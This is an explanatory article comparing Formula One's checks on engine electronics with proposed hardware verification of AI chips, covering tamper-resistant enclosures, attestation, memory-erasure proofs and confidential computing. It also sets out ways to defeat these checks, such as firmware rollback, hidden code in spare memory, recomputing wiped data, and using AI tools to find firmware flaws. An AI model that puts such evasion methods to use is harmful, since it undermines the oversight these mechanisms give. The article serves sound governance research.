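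AI chips are difficult to enclose because they get hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through without leaving an opening for tools. A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design than one for each chip, but it contains more parts that can fail, and ideally nobody should open it for repairs once it is sealed. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

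When the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign statements that others will believe. The owner would still have a working AI chip, so the design can also include a way to destroy the chip. Capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip could be added to existing products. Microscopic fuses spread across the chip would be more thorough, but the manufacturer would have to design them in from the start. The tamper response works separately from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

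The guarantee processor also needs readings that the owner cannot falsify, much as the FIA needs control sensors isolated from team electronics. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design routes all traffic to and from the AI chip through an "interlock", a component that the guarantee processor can read directly. The processor then does not have to rely on the chip's reports about its own activity. By controlling the encryption keys, the processor can also restrict which other chips can read the data.

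The overhead depends on how close to the chip the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with the wider network would take computing work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity, rising to 3 per cent for the fast direct links between chips and 11 per cent for the chip's memory. As a rough guide, they consider an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable in ordinary use, and 5 per cent if regulations require it. On those figures, developers could probably accept encryption of network traffic and perhaps of the direct links, but not of the memory.

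The easiest place for an interlock is the network card, which connects the chips in one server to those in others. Data centres can replace it without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already puts its own cards in Nvidia's racks. But chips joined by direct links bypass the card when they communicate with each other, so the rules would have to treat each such group as a single unit, or the interlock would have to move closer to the chip.

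### What exists and what needs research

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari rated physical inspection as currently deployable and put flexHEG in the third category, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari found that nobody had built the flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in fine detail, but power use is only one of the readings the full design could use.

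| Part | Already available | Still to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Open-source designs for security processors; small control processors on Nvidia's chips | Automatic checks of AI work, on a processor that rival states have audited |
| Secure enclosure | Certified enclosures for cryptographic processors | An enclosure that fits AI chips, lets heat out and resists a state |
| Tamper response | Erasure of secret keys | A dependable way to disable a large AI chip before an attacker can intervene |
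| Interlock | Network cards that handle up to 800 gigabits a second, with built-in encryption | A card that applies the rules, and cover for direct links between chips |

The certified enclosures are the most encouraging precedent. The US government standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140, has four levels, and Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the highest, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. But *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, notes that the standard was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. The agenda still lists a tamper-resistant module containing a full AI accelerator as a suggested project.

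Today's AI chips have some security features, which help cloud companies keep customers' data separate. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protection from the most capable state attackers, makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. H100s count their own operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for enforcement because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where companies are likely to cooperate, and develop sealed designs for international agreements.

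Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic. They estimated that building it into the leading AI chips would take one to four years of design changes, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the new chips would replace older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding modules to existing chips would be quicker, but owners might be able to detach them more easily.

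### A racing team and a state

A Formula One team also has time alone with its hardware between races, but it has to keep bringing the car back to the circuit, where officials called scrutineers can check the seals and serial numbers. A state could keep hundreds of thousands of AI chips in its own data centres for years, study them in specialised laboratories and refuse to let inspectors in.

Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for software flaws, which existing security techniques can in principle address. Well-funded non-state groups could physically attack a limited number of chips. States could do much more to an individual chip, but Ansari thinks doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. A greater danger is that a state could insert a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production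 run would then have it.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the security features of current chips. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, though they cannot say how much it would cost to defeat each one.

Ansari therefore argues for combining tamper evidence with inspection, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The seal does not have to keep a state out of every chip, as long as breaking in leaves a trace. A large prohibited training run needs many chips, so inspectors can examine a random sample rather than every chip.

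Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the seals always show tampering, the inspectors have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of missing every altered chip. With only 100 altered chips, that chance rises to about 74 per cent. But on the earlier assumptions about H100s, 100 chips would need nearly ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Three such inspections in that time would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

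The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any chip and that the seals work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but they think it would be hard to defeat seals across much of a data centre unnoticed, especially if it also had cameras and other protections. The number of altered chips may also understate the damage, because an attacker who took keys from one module could read or imitate messages from the modules that communicate with it.

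Tamper evidence works only against an owner who fears being caught. A state that no longer cared could expel the inspectors, break the seals and start training. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how chips have been used, but if the agreement also restricts future use, they want an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. The FIA has less need for self-destructing ECUs because a team that openly broke its seals would lose its chance to race, which is why it built the car.

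### Backdoors and the choice of chipmaker

Ferrari's worry about McLaren has a more serious equivalent in AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is American, and China would be one of the main parties to any agreement. On 31 July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulators said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

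Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features, saying in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

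A buyer cannot easily verify that denial, and Nvidia also has obligations to the US government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling, and that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His testimony gives China a reason to doubt that Nvidia could be a neutral supplier, though it is not evidence of a backdoor. The United States and China also have no common authority comparable to the FIA, to which both McLaren and Ferrari answered.

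The United States now requires independent testing of some exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. Before export, a laboratory in the United States must test a representative sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the licence application. The exporter must also explain any changes to the chip model's specifications since its launch.

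Like homologation, the rule requires someone other than the manufacturer to check hardware against a declared specification before use. Sampling every shipment could catch changes made after the first batch, which the FIA might miss because it approves a single reference sample. But the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, whereas the FIA does its own homologation. To limit this conflict of interest, the laboratory must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and the Bureau can revoke its qualification at any time. The rule does not require the laboratory to keep a reference chip or seal the chips it tests.

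The testing would also do little to address China's concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in a press release that the testing verifies "performance and security", but the rule names only performance measurements, so a chip with a backdoor could pass. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and the rule gives the Chinese buyer no part in the test. An arrangement closer to the FIA's category a would let Chinese engineers examine the chips under supervision.

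Petrie and colleagues propose an open design as the remedy. The developers would publish the design of the guarantee processor and its software, and all parties would monitor the processor's manufacture. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. The AI chip's design could remain secret because the interlock would control everything that entered or left the chip.

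Openness may be harder to achieve for the enclosure. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how theirs resist tampering, probably because hardware security often depends partly on keeping the design secret. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing guarantee processors from several manufacturers and having them vote on each result, so that no single supplier could decide it. But one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the chip's operation.

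*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does not need a processor both sides trust. Every data cable between a data centre and the outside world would have a tap, with passive splitters to copy the light in optical fibres. Equipment at the taps would record hashes, short digital fingerprints of the data that passed through. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it for compliance without exposing its contents. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Unlike a flexHEG, the taps could not stop a prohibited training run in progress.

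## Checking which software is loaded

Seals show whether anyone has opened a unit, but teams regularly load new software without opening anything, so the FIA also has to check which program each unit contains. It set out its methods in the same 2012 appendix as the homologation procedure, with some checks for the standard ECU and others for the electronics that teams program themselves.

### One version for every car

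The FIA's policy is that every car runs the same version of the standard ECU's software. When the supplier releases a new version, the FIA expects each team to use it at the next race meeting, and a team that wants to keep the old one has to justify this in writing. The ECU also has a "version locking" scheme, which lets a team load only versions on a list the FIA maintains. The list includes a limited number of earlier releases. After each race, the FIA publishes which version or versions each team used.

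Publication lets every team see whether the FIA allowed a rival to run different software, as teams suspected in the 1990s. The common version could still contain a loophole, but every team could use it, and the FIA could replace the software at the next race.

AI chips need a list of permitted versions mainly for security. A manufacturer's approval of a firmware release remains technically valid even after somebody finds a flaw in that release. Suppose release 7 of a chip's firmware lets the owner switch off a FLOP counter, and release 8 fixes this. An owner could bring the flaw back by reinstalling release 7, which still has a valid approval. *FAARM* (2025), a study of firmware on Arm's Mali graphics processors, calls this a rollback attack. It proposes tracking version numbers so that the device rejects outdated firmware.

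That does not help if the owner never installs release 8. The verifier would also have to check which version each chip was running, and stop accepting release 7 once the flaw was known.

*FAARM* describes another gap. An attacker can overwrite firmware after it passes its check but before the processor starts to use it. The proposed defence locks the firmware in place. The FIA's 2020 specification similarly forbids any writing to the ECU's program memory while the unit is running.

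### Checksums and signatures

Teams must register every change to the software in their own units with the FIA before using it. The FIA must also be able to identify the software in each programmable device. It does not accept a version number reported by the device, which a rogue program could copy from the approved program.

One acceptable method is to read out the program image, the exact contents of the program memory. Another is to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from a longer piece of data. If a program consisted of the values 3, 1 and 4, the simplest checksum would be their sum, 8. Changing the last value to 5 would raise the checksum to 9, but rearranging the values as 4, 1 and 3 would leave it at 8.

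Real checksums are harder to forge, but how much harder depends on the type. The FIA had been using CRC32, which is good at catching accidental errors, but a programmer can defeat it by choosing four bytes that make an altered program produce the original value. The 2012 appendix required MD5 for new designs. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, a checksum meant to resist deliberate forgery. By then researchers had known for years how to make two different files with the same MD5 value, and a team that wrote both an innocent program and a cheating one might have been able to exploit this. The 2020 specification also lists SHA-256, a stronger hash.

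The FIA also restricts who can reprogram a unit. It accepts stickers over the programming hatch, passwords, and lists of permitted checksums that only the FIA can update. The most thorough option is a digital signature. The FIA calculates a hash of the program and processes it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact program, but cannot sign a different one. The unit then runs only code that the FIA has signed.

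Both the 2012 appendix and the 2020 specification require each unit to store an FIA "private encryption key". If this is a signing key, a team that extracted it from its own unit could approve its own code. The FIA may have used the term loosely, because an ordinary signature check needs only the public key. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that the device does not have to keep the public key secret, but must prevent anyone from replacing it.

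AI chips already use signatures in a process called secure boot, in which the chip checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature before running it. Ordinary computers once lacked this protection, and Microsoft says attackers exploited the gap with bootkits, malicious programs that take control before the operating system loads. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, which relies on keys fused into the chip during manufacture.

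A valid signature shows that Nvidia released the firmware and that nobody has altered it since. The firmware could still contain a flaw or a hidden function. A verifier can also learn little from the signature about the purpose of a training job, because the same firmware can run both permitted and prohibited training. In Formula One, the FIA approves the software that controls the engine, so its approval covers the behaviour it cares about. A verifier would have to check the training program as well as the firmware to learn as much about an AI chip.

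### Reporting the software to somebody else

Secure boot can stop a chip from running altered firmware, but a verifier elsewhere needs evidence that this happened. Attestation provides it in the form of a signed statement from the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the process on Nvidia's chips, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip contains a secret that Nvidia fused into it. The chip combines this secret with measurements of certain firmware, in effect hashes, to produce an attestation key. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key.
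2. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that connects the key to a genuine Nvidia chip. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The chip sends a report of its measurements, signed with the attestation key.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware, which also carry a signature.

A customer can wait for this check before sending the chip any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. The same process can cover the software on the server's main processor, so a verifier could in principle learn which firmware and training program the server loaded.

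This is more informative than the FIA's list of versions, but it all depends on Nvidia. A Chinese verifier would have to trust an American company's certificates, reference values and online service. Ruiloba Portilla also points out that attestation, unlike secure boot, requires the chip to keep a private key secret. Anyone who extracted that key could forge the chip's attestations.

Even a truthful attestation does not reveal how anyone uses a chip's resources, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. It also describes the chip at only one moment, since the check typically runs once, at startup, according to Nvidia.

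Some team units can run code from RAM, working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A team could load a cheating program there without changing the stored program, and switching off the car would erase the evidence. A similar trick alarmed the FIA in 2000, when it heard of code that teams could destroy after use. The FIA has a simple way to guard against this kind of cheating after its checks.

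The FIA may therefore switch such cars off and on again immediately before the race. After that, nobody may connect an external computer without permission from the FIA's technical delegate until the cars have completed parc fermé, when they are held for inspection. This rule blocks the method by which anyone with a laptop could have enabled Benetton's launch control in seconds in 1994.

A race lasts about two hours, but a large training run can last months. During the run, the chips need a constant supply of data, and engineers may have to fix the software. A verifier could restart the chips and request new attestations, but it could not keep other computers disconnected for the whole run.

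### Filling the spare memory

A checksum may also miss a second program hidden in unused memory. Suppose a team's unit has ten memory slots and the approved program occupies the first six. The team could put a three-slot traction control program in the other four. If the checksum covered only the first six slots, it would not change. If it covered all ten and the FIA expected the last four to contain zeros, the hidden program could calculate the checksum as though the zeros were still there.

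The FIA's answer is to fill the unused slots with random numbers that it supplies, and include them in the checksum:

| Slots | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest unit | Approved program | 83 | 17 | 52 | 96 |
| Unit with a second program | Approved program | 83 | Cheat | Cheat | Cheat |

To calculate the right checksum, the second unit needs the numbers 17, 52 and 96, which the cheating program has overwritten. If the numbers had been three zeros, the unit could easily recreate them, but no rule shorter than the numbers themselves produces these random ones. Keeping a copy would take three more slots, and the unit has none left.

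The team might store the copy in other memory. The FIA therefore warns that it may reject this method for any processor with access to enough additional memory to hold another program. The team could also compress the approved program to free space, since program code is less random than the filler.

A third trick would be to store the correct checksum itself, which takes far less room than the filler. To prevent that, each check has to require a different checksum. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a scheme called SWATT, in which the verifier reveals a secret number at the last moment. This number determines the order in which the device must read its memory, so the device cannot prepare the checksum in advance. The FIA's appendix does not specify a comparable step.

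*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of experiments at the engineering company Amodo Design, describes the closest AI counterpart, which researchers call a proof of secure erasure. The verifier has the owner fill all of a server's memory with known random-looking numbers, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the answers are correct and arrive in time, the memory has no room for an undeclared model or program.

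A rack of AI servers might have 500 terabytes to fill, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo's system instead generates the numbers on the server from a short seed, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). This gives the owner a new way to cheat, by keeping the seed, discarding the numbers and recalculating them on request.

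The method makes such recalculation too slow. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so recalculating one means recalculating many others. In the Amodo tests, the main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the assumed time limit of one millisecond. The engineers arranged the numbers so that recalculating any number the verifier might request would take at least 65,536 hashes.

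This security takes time. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would have taken more than 60 hours and required about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made it much faster. From tests on H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Doing that every day would take up about 3 per cent of the tray's working time. Wiping 15 terabytes of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours, unless the system can write to several disks at once.

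The verifier also has to prevent servers from helping one another. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* says a server can fetch data from another server's memory in one or two microseconds. A one-millisecond limit would leave plenty of time for that, so the verifier would have to disconnect the server or simultaneously wipe every machine the server could reach. Bursuc and colleagues designed their protocols to withstand outside help, but for simple, low-cost devices rather than clusters of AI chips.

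The wipe always leaves a little memory untouched, because the server needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. Samdorey expects this remainder to be less than one gibibyte. That would be a serious gap in Formula One, where the 2020 specification requires only 128 megabytes to store all the ECU's control programs. In an AI server, it could hold a model of about a billion weights at one byte each, which is far smaller than a frontier model. But it could easily hold a program designed to interfere with later checks.

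A successful wipe shows that the server started clean but, like the FIA's restart, doesn't show what the owner loads afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a flexHEG could compare a chip's memory with the declared workload while the chip is running. Without such a device, the verifier would have to recompute samples of the work or monitor the network.

### The FIA can see everything

The FIA's strongest check is its right to inspect the ECU. Under the 2020 specification, it must be able to extract the ECU's code, configuration, communications and data at any time. During a race meeting, an inspector can power the unit from a separate battery and connect a laptop, and only the FIA can clear the logged data. The supplier's tools must also produce a human-readable audit trail showing who accessed the ECU and how its configuration changed.

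A team and its engine manufacturer can hide data from each other, but not from the FIA. The specification also forbids the supplier from including security "fuses" that would block access to a stored program.

Teams accept this because the FIA does not race against them and they cannot compete without its approval. Confidentiality is the main difference between checking an ECU and checking an AI data centre. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the verifier would represent a rival. A team that lost its software to a competitor might lose an advantage for a season or two, but a rival that copied a developer's weights would have the finished model, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop. The developer's servers may also hold customers' private data or a government's military work.

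Hashes partly solve this problem. Suppose a developer hashes its training code in March and gives only the hash to the verifier. If the verifier asks for the code in June, the developer has to produce a file with the same hash, so it cannot substitute a more innocent-looking version. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing keeps the verifier from working out short or predictable contents by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

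Ruiloba Portilla describes a way to build a record during training that resembles the FIA's audit trail. The chip would hash and sign the model's weights at random intervals, and investigators could later use the hashes to trace which chips had trained the model. Unlike the FIA, the verifier could not read the entries. A hash can show whether the developer later changed what it declared, but somebody still has to examine the original to check that it complied.

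Confidential computing could allow that examination without exposing the original. It creates an enclave, a protected area in which the hardware encrypts data and isolates the running program, even from the computer's operator. Both sides would first agree on a checking program, such as a safety test. The enclave would run it on the developer's code or model, release only the result, and attest that the agreed program had produced it. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that if one side wanted to keep the checking program's code secret, trusted software in an enclave, possibly an AI agent, could review that code and vouch for it. Both sides would then have to trust the reviewing software's judgement.

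Confidential computing on AI chips has improved quickly. In April 2026 Ansari described it as limited to one chip at a time, which made it unsuitable for frontier training. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that also encrypt the direct links between chips. Covering an entire data centre is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the existing technologies as a patchwork and proposes extending them and adding security cameras that outsiders can check.

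Companies developed confidential computing to protect customers' data from the people who run the computers, which makes it awkward for regulators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which covers only the running of finished models, notes that an enclave disables debugging tools that could monitor the program inside. The FIA bans that kind of secrecy from its ECUs. An enclave helps inspectors only if the developer has to run an agreed checker inside it. Otherwise, the enclave could hide prohibited training from them as effectively as it hides a customer's data from a cloud company.

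The party under suspicion also owns the hardware. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust any commercial supplier to resist its own government. Cankaya's design instead uses network taps that give the verifier only hashes. A facility on the developer's site checks the original data by having computers trusted by different parties repeat the work, and it releases a result only if their outputs match. The verifier never receives the underlying data, even in encrypted form.

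### AI systems that search for flaws

Signed firmware is a weaker safeguard if attackers can easily find flaws in it. An owner who exploited the right flaw might make a chip attest that it is running approved firmware while it runs something else. In 2026 AI systems became much better at finding such flaws, and most of the public evidence is about Anthropic's Mythos models.

Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation* (2026) reported in May that researchers had used Mythos to find and exploit a kernel memory vulnerability on Apple's M5 chip. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so this example is better evidence about the software on a modern chip than about the chip's circuits. *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, a company that supplies chip designers, is more relevant to sealed firmware. It reports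 that Mythos found ways to take full control of smartphones through their firmware, as well as bugs in widely used cryptographic software.

Arteris's *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* also cites a rise in hardware vulnerabilities recorded in the US national database, from one in 2010 to 115 in 2020 and 566 in 2025. These figures are weak evidence about AI, because most of the increase came before the 2026 models, and because after 2018 chipmakers set up teams to look for such flaws. They do show that chips contain more weaknesses than people once assumed.

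Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cautions that Anthropic published Mythos's successes without saying how often it wrongly reported a flaw. Similar models have described plausible vulnerabilities in code that was already correct. False alarms are a nuisance for a company with millions of lines of code to repair, but they matter less to a state that owns thousands of the chips, because it can test each reported flaw in private until one works.

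Defenders can use the same tools. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says Intel will use Claude Mythos Preview to scan its drivers and firmware, and will try it on some hardware. A manufacturer can run these scans before it sells a chip and fix the flaws it finds. Outsiders have less opportunity to help with Nvidia's firmware because it is closed-source.

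None of these findings involves the secure boot or attestation code of an AI chip, but they still weaken the case for relying on large amounts of secret firmware over many years, especially against a state with its own AI systems. They matter less for a small processor with a published design, such as the one planned for flexHEG, because defenders could search all of its code before anyone installed it. Cankaya would go further and rely only on very simple logic that engineers can mathematically prove correct.

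Flaws are also harder to fix than in Formula One, where the FIA can require new software on every car at the next race. Secure boot often begins with code built permanently into the chip, which makes it hard to tamper with but also hard to fix. If someone found a serious flaw in that code, the verifier might have to stop accepting attestations from every chip of that model.

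## Limiting what users may configure

Even with approved software and unmodified hardware, the standard ECU needs many settings. Teams choose this setup data to suit each engine, driver and circuit. In its 2012 appendix, the FIA reminded teams that they were responsible for keeping their setup of the ECU's software consistent with the technical and sporting rules, which implies that approved software could be configured to break them.

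According to Hynes's *The Watchmen* (2014), every car's ECU ran the same control code until the end of 2013, and teams could configure that code but not change it. The disputes over engine control in 2011 and 2012 therefore arose from the teams' settings alone.

### Racing without traction control

Before the 2008 season, Renault estimated that losing traction control and similar aids would slow its cars by up to 0.4 seconds a lap, according to Rediff's *Main rule changes for 2008 F1 season* (2008). Drivers welcomed the new emphasis on skill but worried about safety in the wet. In Autosport's *TC ban 'won't improve racing'*, the Williams technical director, Sam Michael, said that drivers had been pressing the accelerator flat and leaving the rest to the electronics. He expected them to have to use it more gently, and expected "no more cheating stories". Mike Gascoyne of the Spyker team thought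 cheating would be much harder but did not rule it out.

*RA808E*, Honda's history of its 2008 engine, describes how the company adapted to the standard ECU. Honda's own traction control had run the engine on four cylinders at low speeds and brought in the other four one at a time as the driver pressed the pedal. The standard ECU switched straight from four cylinders to eight, and the sudden torque made the back of the car slide on the way out of corners. Honda made the car easier to drive again with settings that the rules allowed. It refined its engine maps, the tables that relate pedal position, engine speed and torque, and tuned them for each circuit.

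### How a torque map can soften wheelspin

In the *Hungarian Grand Prix Technical Feature*, Renault's Rob White describes two maps. The driver torque map sets how much torque the driver requests at each combination of pedal position and engine speed. The ECU then uses the engine torque map to open the throttles far enough to deliver that torque. The table below shows parts of two possible driver torque maps, with invented torque figures in newton-metres (Nm).

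| Pedal position | Engine speed | Flat map | Sloping map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9,000 rpm | 200 Nm | 200 Nm |
| 40% | 10,000 rpm | 200 Nm | 160 Nm |
| 60% | 9,000 rpm | 300 Nm | 300 Nm |
| 60% | 10,000 rpm | 300 Nm | 260 Nm |

Suppose a driver leaves a slow corner with the pedal at 40 per cent and the engine at 9,000 rpm, where both maps request 200 Nm. If the rear tyres start to spin, the engine speeds up with them, because the gearbox connects the two. By 10,000 rpm the wheels are turning 11 per cent faster. The flat map still requests 200 Nm, which helps keep the tyres spinning, while the sloping map requests 160 Nm, which gives them a better chance of gripping again.

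The sloping map cuts torque without any information about wheelspin. It makes the same cut at 10,000 rpm when the tyres are gripping perfectly, and the driver has to press the pedal further to get the torque back. The map is much cruder than traction control, but it gives the driver some of the same help.

The FIA limits the shape of the maps to keep that help small. The FIA's *Section C* (2024), an early issue of the technical rules for 2026, requires torque demand to increase "monotonically" with pedal travel, so pressing harder can never reduce it. Above 4,000 rpm, with the pedal held still, demand may fall by no more than 0.045 Nm per extra rpm. The sloping map passes because it loses 40 Nm over 1,000 rpm, or 0.04 Nm per rpm, but a map that fell from 200 Nm to 50 Nm over the same range would fail.

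### Engine maps that fed the diffuser

In 2011 teams used engine maps to improve the car's aerodynamics. The diffuser, an upward-sloping channel under the tail, speeds up the air beneath the car, which presses the car onto the road. Teams had aimed their exhausts at the diffuser to strengthen this effect. The exhaust flow would normally drop when the driver lifted off the accelerator for a corner, just when the car needed grip, so engineers wrote maps that kept the throttles partly open.

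The FIA explained its objection in an interview it conducted itself, which Autosport published as *Q & A*. The FIA had assumed any aerodynamic benefit was incidental to producing torque, until it saw some "quite extreme" maps. It considered these "arguably illegal", depending on whether a team had created them for any purpose other than torque.

The FIA struggled to turn that judgement into a limit. It first wrote to the teams on 12 May, but postponed its cap because it could not easily stop the extreme maps without also stopping legitimate ones. On 14 June it announced a simpler restriction. From the European Grand Prix in Valencia, teams could no longer plug in a computer to change maps between qualifying and the race. Some had been using extreme maps for a few qualifying laps and then loading others that the engine could survive for a whole race. Drivers could still make fine adjustments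 from the steering wheel, as Pitpass' *Q&A with Charlie Whiting* (2011) explains.

The FIA introduced the cap at the British Grand Prix in July. According to Dodgins in *Inside the exhaust soap opera*, the expected limits with the driver off the pedal were throttles 10 per cent open at 12,000 rpm and 20 per cent at 18,000 rpm. Renault argued that its engines needed different settings to stay reliable. The FIA had already made a small concession to Mercedes and felt it could hardly refuse Renault. By Saturday morning it had decided that it had conceded too much, and it went back to its original figures.

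After two meetings that weekend, the teams unanimously agreed to return to the Valencia rule and not to protest one another's maps for the rest of the season. The cap had lasted one race, and Motor Sport's *Diffuser row finally defused* concluded that it had been impossible to police.

For 2012 the FIA changed the hardware instead, moving the exhaust exits higher and away from the diffuser, so teams had much less to gain from the engine maps. An inspector can check the position of a pipe without deciding why an engineer chose a setting.

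### Red Bull's torque map at Hockenheim

The arguments continued after the exhausts were moved. On the morning of the German Grand Prix at Hockenheim in July 2012, the FIA's technical delegate, Jo Bauer, reported both Red Bull cars to the stewards, the officials who rule on breaches at a race. In his report, reproduced in the FIA's *Red Bull avoid sanction* (2012), Bauer said that the engines were producing significantly less torque in the middle of their speed range than at earlier races. Renault's Rémi Taffin put the difference at around 10 per cent in *Red Bull engine mapping* (2012).

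Under Article 5.5.3, a fully pressed pedal had to demand at least the engine's maximum torque at the current engine speed. Bauer argued that the engines could deliver more torque than the map requested. Hughes (2012), in *Decoding the Red Bull engine map controversy*, explains that the FIA meant the most torque the engine was capable of, while Red Bull took the rule to mean the most the engine could produce with that day's map.

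Suppose the engine produced 300 Nm at 12,000 rpm in one race, and a new map that fired the spark later cut this to 270 Nm in the next. Red Bull read the rule to mean that 270 Nm was now the maximum, so a pedal that demanded 270 Nm complied. The stewards did not accept all the team's arguments, but they found no breach of the rule "as the regulation is written" and took no action.

Hughes thought Red Bull was trying to send more exhaust gas towards the diffuser and rear brake ducts. Taffin accepted that the map did this slightly, but rated the effect at 1 or 1.5 on a scale where the 2011 maps scored 10. White said that lower torque could make the engine smoother and help the driver manage the tyres. Taffin and White both denied that the map imitated traction control. Taffin pointed out that traction control is "closed loop", meaning it measures the result and corrects it. They were right about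 the mechanism, but traction control also smooths power and reduces tyre wear.

The FIA changed the rule within three days. Autosport's *Red Bull Racing forced to alter engine mapping from Hungarian Grand Prix* reported that each team had to nominate a map from the first four races of the season as a reference. Above 6,000 rpm, a team's torque curves could differ from the reference by no more than 2 per cent, although teams could request changes for exceptional atmospheric conditions. If the reference was 300 Nm, a team could use 294 to 306 Nm but not 270 Nm, regardless of how it interpreted "maximum".

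Whiting, by then the FIA's race director, instead described the limit as 2.5 degrees of ignition timing either side of the reference in a briefing published by the FIA (2013). The directive may have limited both torque and ignition timing, since changing the timing is the usual way to reduce torque. When some teams wanted to exceed the limit in 2013, Whiting told them that a technical directive, the FIA's written guidance on applying a rule, stays in force until it is written into the rules or another directive replaces it.

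### One engine mode, and the record on traction control

By 2020 a typical engine had a standard race mode, a more powerful qualifying mode and up to nine others in between. *F1's 'Party mode' ban*, an explanation on Formula One's website, says that the qualifying modes allowed higher revs, more aggressive ignition and fuller use of the battery, but wore the engine out faster.

In August the FIA told teams that it would require a single engine mode for qualifying and the race. In a letter obtained by RaceFans (2020), it said that the growing complexity of the modes made it harder to confirm that engines complied, and suggested that some uses might count as driver aids. Earlier that year the FIA had reached a confidential settlement with Ferrari over the team's engine. Autosport's *F1 qualifying engine mode ban postponed to Italian GP* reports that the FIA delayed the change by one race to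 give manufacturers time for testing.

The FIA removed settings partly because there were too many to check. It had not announced that any particular mode was illegal. The April issue of its technical rules, *Section C* (2026), still requires a single engine mode on every competitive lap outside free practice.

The FIA does not appear to have proved a traction-control breach by any team since 2008. In 2013 the former team owner Giancarlo Minardi claimed that Sebastian Vettel's Red Bull had been applying power 50 metres earlier than its rivals in Singapore, and that its engine sounded as if it were using traction control. Whiting replied that Bauer had found no irregularities, according to *FIA backs Vettel amid cheat claims* (2013).

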